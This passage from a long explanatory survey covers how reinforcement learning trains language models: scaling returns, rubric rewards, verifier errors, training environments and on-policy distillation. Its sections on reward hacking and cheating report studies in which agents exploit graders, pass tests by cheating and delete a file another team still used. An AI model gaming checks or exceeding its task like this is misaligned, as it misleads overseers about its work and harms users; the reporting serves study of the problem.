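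Beren Millidge at first agreed with this reasoning, but couldn't reconcile it with how quickly reinforcement learning works. It can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection in a few hundred or thousand steps. Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to the task a developer cares about. It helps the model predict every word, including words that don't affect whether an answer is right, while the single bit at the end of a rollout is entirely about whether the model succeeded.

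Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts is one way to test this. It gives feedback on every token, so it should easily beat reinforcement learning if the amount of information is what matters. Millidge says it does worse in practice, but gives no figures. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning makes every word of a successful attempt more likely, whether or not the word helped. In reinforcement learning, when a phrase is equally common in right and wrong attempts, the right ones make it more likely and the wrong ones make it less likely, so most of the effect cancels out.

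Millidge calls the explanation speculative. It does not contradict Ord's count of bits, and it suggests similar limits to reinforcement learning. With so few bits, the method can make only small changes relative to what the base model already knows, and it could never teach a model English from scratch. Developers have to use mid-training to bring the model close to the behaviour they want, and the gains from reinforcement learning are then concentrated in the tasks they reward.

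### Reading the o1 and o3 charts

Ord's other argument compares the returns to reinforcement learning with the returns to test-time compute, using OpenAI's launch graph for o1 and a later chart that extends the training curve to o3. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 graph, but the axes are logarithmic and each covers a factor of about 100. Ord read these figures from the charts, which use two versions of the AIME:

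| What increased | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 100x | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100x | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep as the test-time line. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or a factor of roughly 10,000 instead of 100. The factor is about 4,000 if each tenfold increase adds 16.5 points, and about 7,000 if it adds 15.5.

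The rule implies that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times as much test-time compute. Ord checked this against o3, which had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. OpenAI's charts show that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

Poor returns didn't matter much while reinforcement learning used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both take 100, the same increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading labs were close to using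 equal compute for both, and that gains requiring little extra compute would soon end. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI have since come to use far more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer answers well, but argues that the resulting costs fall quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

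Other estimates of the fall are even higher. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel puts it at about 60 times a year for equal quality, as 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人*, a Chinese account of an interview. But benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use. Falling prices also don't help the first user of a new ability, who still pays the full amount. Nor have they made compute plentiful, since demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

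Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000, which rests on a few points from charts with missing labels. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of training costs, and better algorithms and training tasks have probably made the line steeper since. In experiments at much smaller scale, Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of plain GRPO. If OpenAI had doubled its slope in the same way, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute would give the improvement that Ord thought would take 10,000 times more.

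The comparison also doesn't work for some tasks. Reinforcement learning has enabled models to do things that no amount of extra test-time compute could have achieved before, including many of METR's longer tasks, so those gains can't be converted into an equivalent amount of test-time compute. Ord's rule fairly describes two early models on one mathematics competition, but it is a weak basis for predicting how far reinforcement learning can go.

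### Ceiling and efficiency

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, made the largest public attempt to measure these returns, using more than 400,000 GPU hours. They found that a model's pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as its reinforcement learning compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe can therefore have a high ceiling but use compute inefficiently, or the reverse.

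Suppose two recipes both start at 30% with B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 55% and gets halfway from 30% to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% and takes 4,000 GPU hours to get halfway. After 4,000 hours the first leads by 53.5% to 47.5%, but after 16,000 hours the second leads by 62.9% to 54.9%. A lab that compared them only in short runs would pick the first, even though the second scores higher in long runs.

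The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours of their longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between the rollout and training software, had one of the largest effects, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it. Larger batches and longer rollouts slowed improvement at first but led to a higher final score. Most of the other popular refinements, including ways of normalising advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

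But these labels depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then removed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. Going back to DAPO's loss mostly reduced efficiency, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. In the combined recipe, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

A is the ceiling for one model practising repeatedly on one set of about 50,000 problems, not for reinforcement learning in general. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. New kinds of task may raise the ceiling too. A lab could therefore keep improving its models by training larger ones or adding new kinds of task, even if the gains from each model and set of problems level off.

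It is hard to predict a run's ceiling from its early results. The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis, and Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs on a Qwen model, and both fitted almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for programming and planning.

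### What pretraining adds to the returns

Khatri and colleagues held the base model fixed in most of their experiments, so they couldn't say how pretraining affects the curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using chess, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible moves, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model received a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

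They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the range they tested, a model's score R after reinforcement learning roughly follows

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. C is the reinforcement learning compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at C₀, and g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C.

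Better pretraining raised both the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and the gain from each tenfold increase. Lower loss predicted a higher score (rank correlation 0.93 to 0.99), and more pretraining tokens went with a larger gain (correlation 0.84). Suppose one model scores 40% at C₀ and gains 6 points per tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained one scores 50% and gains 8. After a tenfold increase, they score 46% and 58%, so the gap widens from 10 points to 12.

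The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore depends on the size of the compute budget. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little on a weak model. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues also used the formula to compare budgets across model sizes. They estimate that the best share is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is.

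SemiAnalysis's figures imply a far more lopsided split, with post-training taking 89% of the combined compute for pretraining and post-training. This doesn't show that the labs are dividing their compute badly, because a lab can reuse one base model for several generations, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while every generation needs new reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis's figures may also include experiments. And Shen and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, but the same number of operations can take chips longer when they generate rollouts than when they process pretraining text.

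The chess results suggest that a lab can't neglect pretraining for long, because a better base model makes each further round of reinforcement learning more productive. This is a reason to agree with Kourabi and Patel, who expected OpenAI to progress faster after it fixed its pretraining problems.

Shen and colleagues also examined how training changed the model's choice of moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong favourites more likely while the correct move stayed out of the top three. This mixture helps explain why accuracy on a single attempt kept rising while the share of puzzles that larger models solved within 16 attempts barely changed. More pretraining often improved that share more than reinforcement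 learning did.

After training, the models considered more candidate moves but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar mixture in a language model. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16. The base model might also have found binary search with more attempts, so this is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems from the 12.7% figure.

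Chess is a narrow test, and the formula fails when models get close to a perfect score. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and steeper gains from reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a comparable study of a model close in size to the leading ones.

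### Did better environments cause a jump?

In 2025 some people expected a sudden leap in ability once labs obtained good environments for reinforcement learning, because they thought labs had scaled it up with poor ones. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Greenblatt expected better environments to be an important source of progress for a year or two, but thought the existing trend already reflected such improvements. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks huge to the people working on it, and progress would slow without these advances.

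One objection was that labs had only just begun to take environments seriously. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as valuable, so the net gain would be modest. Another objection was that labs had been botching their largest training runs and would soon stop. Greenblatt thought that fixing this was unlikely to be worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress.

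Greenblatt also estimated that a twentieth of a leading company's spending might come to $1 billion a year, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000. Greenblatt put the computing cost of training on one hard software task at perhaps $10 to $1,000, which would justify spending a similar amount on building the task.

Spending has since grown well beyond this. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis discussion, that the labs' data budgets will pass $10 billion in 2026 and that a single high-quality software engineering task can sell for more than $10,000. That price is at least ten times Greenblatt's top figure for the computing cost, though a lab can use a task in several training runs. Good environments also take time to design. Epoch AI cites the shortage of high-quality post-training data as one reason OpenAI didn't do far more post-training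 on its models before GPT-5.

Greenblatt was right that environments would remain a major part of progress, but progress has been faster than the trend Greenblatt expected to continue. Greenblatt extended that trend to project that within three years models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked software tasks that take a professional a month. To get there from o3's time horizon of about 1.5 hours, the horizon would have to grow a little under fivefold a year. METR later estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year.

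Progress was much faster than Greenblatt predicted, although it came as a steeper trend rather than the sudden jump he was arguing against. It also doesn't show that the people who predicted a surge from better environments were right about the cause. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI helping with research. Greenblatt had considered a narrower version of this, in which models build their own training environments, but he expected it to have little visible effect on overall progress. He also thought models might need about three more years before they could do most of that work.

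## Can the method work where answers are hard to check?

Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. A mathematics task often needs only a question and a known answer, with no environment, and many software projects already include tests. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at AI labs and companies that build reinforcement learning environments. One researcher told them that the work had started with code and mathematics, which were still the most plentiful kinds of task.

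Many requests to language models have no answer that a program can check. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues cite an estimate in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) that 56.4% of use is open-ended, such as advice, explanations and creative writing. A reward model trained on human comparisons can score these answers, but it is prone to over-optimisation. The main alternative is to give a language model a list of criteria and have it grade the answers.

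### A rubric as the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each question. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r(q, a) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

With a single criterion that a program can check, this is ordinary RLVR.

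One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A language model turned the reference answer into seven criteria. Suppose answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780 without a warning, while answer B recommends 150 and explains the risk but shows no working.

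| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Notes that the blood results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
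| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Answer A scores 2.0/5.3, or 0.38, and answer B scores 0.49. A checker that looked only for the right dose would have given them 0 and 1. Partial credit helps a weak model, which might never get everything right, but it also gives answer A more than a third of the marks even though it is dangerous. If the other attempts in the group averaged 0.2, GRPO would make answer A more likely.

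Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark out of ten, and it did best overall. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge, and did the same for science. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, the looser version raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on the science test GPQA Diamond. These are relative gains, so 7% on a score of 30 would be about two points.

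A smaller experiment shows where the gain comes from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |
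| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric added 12 points to the plain judge's result. A reference answer alone added about 8 points, as did a rubric written without a reference answer. A developer who already has good reference answers can therefore get most of the benefit without a rubric. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the exact weights seem to matter little. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

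GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench results, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. GPQA is multiple choice, so it avoids this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. Other researchers have used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss.

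### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can stop being useful during training. Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories, using a fixed rubric to score them, and its reward rose almost to the maximum. But an outside judge compared its stories with the original model's and found no consistent improvement as training went on.

Their alternative relies on the fact that it is easier to recognise a good story than to write one, even for the same model. It works as follows:

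1. The model writes a group of stories from the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion.
3. Each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. After every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half.

In a group of eight, a story that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or 0.71. Once there are four criteria, the newest counts for half and each of the others for a sixth. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. The model therefore can't push all its scores to the maximum, as it nearly did with the fixed rubric.

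Motwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. On a writing test called FictionBench, GPT-5.2 chose them 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. On a second writing test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training. On HealthBench, the new method improved on the original model by 14.6%.

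Performance kept rising for more than 1,000 steps, while with the fixed rubric it stopped improving after a few hundred. The method needs a list of criteria, but no stronger model or human comparisons. It also needs the model to be better at judging writing than at producing it. That gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one, which suggests the method may work well for larger models.

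### When the checker is wrong

Even in mathematics and programming, checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* collects error rates from 58 studies and finds that the type of error tends to depend on the checker. Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Software tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. For 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests. Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

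Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such mistakes make a model worse. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Its rate of change is

(1 − q) × dp/dt − p × dq/dt.

The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers, and the second is the correctness lost as more of the accepted answers are wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls when the second term is larger, that is, when

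p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt.

Suppose a verifier accepts half of a model's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. Training then raises the acceptance rate to 60%. If a quarter of the accepted answers are now wrong, the model is no better than before. If 30% are wrong, only 42% of its answers are correct, although its reward has gone up by a fifth.

The problem can get worse as training continues, because as wrong answers become a larger part of what the verifier accepts, they supply a larger part of the training signal. Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem, since the verifier gives the same rewards whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong. For the same reason, a KL penalty can't guarantee a fix. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by another method. When the researchers used such audits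 to correct the training of a language model whose correctness was falling, its correctness began to rise again.

This seems to conflict with experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026). They trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20% of groups left the final score within one point of normal, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. Reversing 40% or more lowered the score sharply. They tested on only 90 problems, and the confidence interval for the 20% result includes a loss of nearly three points.

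Most of this tolerance follows from how advantages are calculated. Reversing every result in a group also reverses every advantage, so if this happens with probability e, the average update is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. When 20% of groups are reversed, the average update is 60% of its correct size, and at 50% it is zero. Scattered errors did more damage. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered the best score from 90.0% to 85.4%.

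The two papers are compatible because they cover different kinds of mistakes. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no pattern to learn. Moya and colleagues studied accepted errors that stay the same throughout training, which a model can learn to produce. In an arithmetic experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate checker and 0.6% with this one. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

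A checker's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on. Open-ended tasks are at greater risk because language model judges have consistent weaknesses. In one run, a judge rated phrases that introduce reasoning too highly, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Adding more judges gives limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much independent judgement as two. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, replacing the Python tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge lowered the best score only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but a 4-billion-parameter judge lowered it to 70.4%.

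### Building an office for a model to practise in

Many valuable tasks are harder to check than a mathematics problem but easier to check than a short story. A grader can check whether a model has filed an expense report correctly, but only if the model has a program to file it in. Companies build working copies of programs such as Slack and Excel, and a grader compares the finished spreadsheet or customer record with a reference. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected this kind of office work to be a major area of growth.

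At the time, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. The computing needed to train on a task could easily cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, of $2,400 in computing per task. A cheap but faulty task can therefore waste more money than it saves.

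The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking. In software tasks, models had searched for published solutions or looked at later versions of the code, which already contained the fix. Finding such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Setting the right difficulty is another problem, since a task the model always fails may be impossible. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

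Some failures were more mundane. One lab researcher complained that people used AI to copy websites, and that the copies were buggy and useless for training. Another said it was hard to keep contractors motivated and to make sure they weren't getting a language model to do their work. A grader that only runs tests also gives a clumsy program the same score as a well-designed one if both pass.

### Tasks that can't be repeated

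Progress has been slower in computer use than in programming, even though computer use should suit RLVR well because it is usually easy to check whether a model has, for example, bought the right item. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that a developer must be able both to check the result and to run the same task many times in parallel from the same starting point. He calls the second requirement "grindability".

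A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all practise the checkout process on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. This is a serious obstacle when training takes as many attempts as R1-Zero's, which needed about 5.3 million rollouts. If each were a five-minute purchase, one agent would need about 50 years to make them all, while agents working in parallel in 10,000 simulated shops could finish in under two days.

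Patel gives other possible reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up. A quick catch-up is also possible under the argument, because models that are good at programming could build accurate copies of websites themselves. Barber and Denain's interviews support the point about simulators, since they describe good copies as expensive and bad ones as useless.

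Simulators would help much less with starting a business or winning an election. Results take months or years, and nobody can run the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Patel thinks repetition matters because models learn very little from each attempt in training. A method that let them learn more from each attempt would need fewer repetitions, so Patel looks to learning from deployment for the next advance.

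### Guessing and sameness

A reward of 1 or 0 also teaches a model to guess. "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, saying "I don't know" seven times and guessing correctly once. GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each "I don't know" an advantage of −0.38, so training makes the model less likely to say "I don't know".

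This reward doesn't discourage overconfidence either, because a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model sounds certain or doubtful. A penalty for wrong answers would help. If a wrong answer lost 0.25 points, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the chance of success was above 20%. A rubric can also give credit for admitting uncertainty. The rest of a model's training affects how overconfident it becomes too, since GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training before labs used RLVR widely.

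Loss of variety is easier to measure. In Motwani and colleagues' writing experiment, the model trained on a fixed rubric kept 73% of the original model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, while the model trained with changing criteria kept 93%. Less variety may be acceptable in mathematics, where one good method is enough, but in fiction it is a fault in itself. A judge that scores one story at a time won't detect that the model keeps writing similar stories.

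### How often models cheat

A model that has learned to satisfy graders may keep looking for shortcuts when it works for users. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

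Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

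Leading labs all rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a range this wide suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause frequent cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view after testing models' hacking skills. The Decoder quotes it as saying that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". Every model tested cheated at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, each over 475 runs. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

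Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and audited every attempt. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions and the threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they made four models cheat more.

The situation also makes a large difference to how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% did.

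### Does training carry over to uncheckable work?

Rubrics and simulated offices would matter less if practice on checkable tasks made models better at everything else. Patel describes such transfer as the labs' main bet and an open question. The public evidence suggests that only a little of the benefit carries over.

DeepSeek's scores for R1 are a rough test. The first round of reinforcement learning, on reasoning problems alone, raised accuracy on the AIME by 15 points and the AlpacaEval preference score by about 6. The last round added reward models for general requests, and AlpacaEval rose by more than 25 points. AlpacaEval is close to what those reward models measure, so the comparison favours the last round, but practice on reasoning clearly did not produce the same gain. Similarly, Epoch AI found that reasoning models gained little on a creative writing test. Motwani and colleagues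 say that the gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as labs have scaled up reinforcement learning.

The kind of task a model trains on probably matters. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Patel worries more about the length of tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in an interview that models can get worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, but admits that this may read too much into the remark.

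Gunjal and colleagues' gain on GPQA shows that training on graded open-ended answers can help with checkable questions. That is useful to a developer who has good rubrics, but the labs are counting on the reverse effect, that training on checkable questions will improve open-ended answers.

Cheating learned in training can also carry over to other behaviour. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 found more serious misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat during training. This may not happen in every model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers tried to produce cheating through reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. This was harder than they expected, possibly because Qwen 3 models tended not to extend a cheat from one problem to others. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models extended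 cheats much more readily.

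## What training methods have been added since 2025?

Lambert said in November 2026 that post-training recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. DeepSeek made R1 by taking one model through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many developers now train a separate specialist for each kind of task and then merge the specialists into a single model. They do this using on-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, but with feedback from another model.

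### Grading every token

In ordinary distillation, the student model learns from answers that a stronger teacher model wrote, so it trains only on situations the teacher gets into. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and may make more mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but a pass or fail at the end doesn't show where an attempt went wrong.

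On-policy distillation works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and reports the probability it would have given each token, based on the question and the tokens before it.
3. The algorithm compares the two models' probabilities to give each token its own advantage.
4. The update then works as in GRPO.

If p is the student and p_T the teacher, the advantage of token aₜ is

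Aₜ = log( p_T(aₜ | q, a₍<t₎) / p(aₜ | q, a₍<t₎) ),

where a₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. The average of this over the tokens the student might write is −KL(p ‖ p_T), so raising the advantage lowers the KL divergence between the two models. Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's tokens, while ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's.

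Suppose a student model must compute 2 + 3 × 4 and replies with two tokens, the operation it does first and the result. For the first token, the student gives "+" and "×" a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The student writes "+" and then "20". Adding first leads to 20, so both models give "20" a probability of 90% after "+". The last column assumes that half of the attempts in the student's group were right.

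| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage in on-policy distillation | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 50% | 5% | −2.30 | −1 |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1 |

GRPO penalizes both tokens equally, while on-policy distillation penalizes only the one that caused the error. If the student had written "×", that token's advantage would have been +0.64. The reverse KL divergence at the first token is 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83.

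Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives an example in which a small Qwen model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as plain arithmetic. A larger Qwen model scored each token of the answer. It penalised the tokens that began each wrong turn, but not the wrong final answer, because that followed from everything before it.

This method is simple to implement because a developer can adapt existing RLHF code by changing one line, so that the KL penalty compares the student with a teacher instead of the student's starting model. The teacher only scores the student's answers, which is much faster than generating them, and it can score unfinished ones.

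On-policy distillation also takes little compute when a good teacher model is already available. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a small model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the compute needed to train a teacher better than the student.

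Thinking Machines ran a fairer test with two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter base model. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used that copy to teach the other. The second copy matched the first in under 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. In another run, a student model nearly matched its teacher on the AIME after 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem.

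The company says this is because reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which a student model can learn quickly once another model has found it. On-policy distillation can therefore copy the results of reinforcement learning with little compute, but it can't replace the search.

The method descends from a 2010 imitation learning technique. Researchers applied it to language models in 2023, but it became a standard part of large open training recipes only in 2026.

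### Merging specialists

The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the multi-teacher version in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) to avoid a see-saw effect, in which training a model on one skill makes it worse at another. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model, then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. The general model then answered questions of every kind, and the specialist for each kind graded the tokens. Xiaomi also added the ordinary advantage for a correct result, so the general model could get credit for a good answer to which the specialist gave a low probability.

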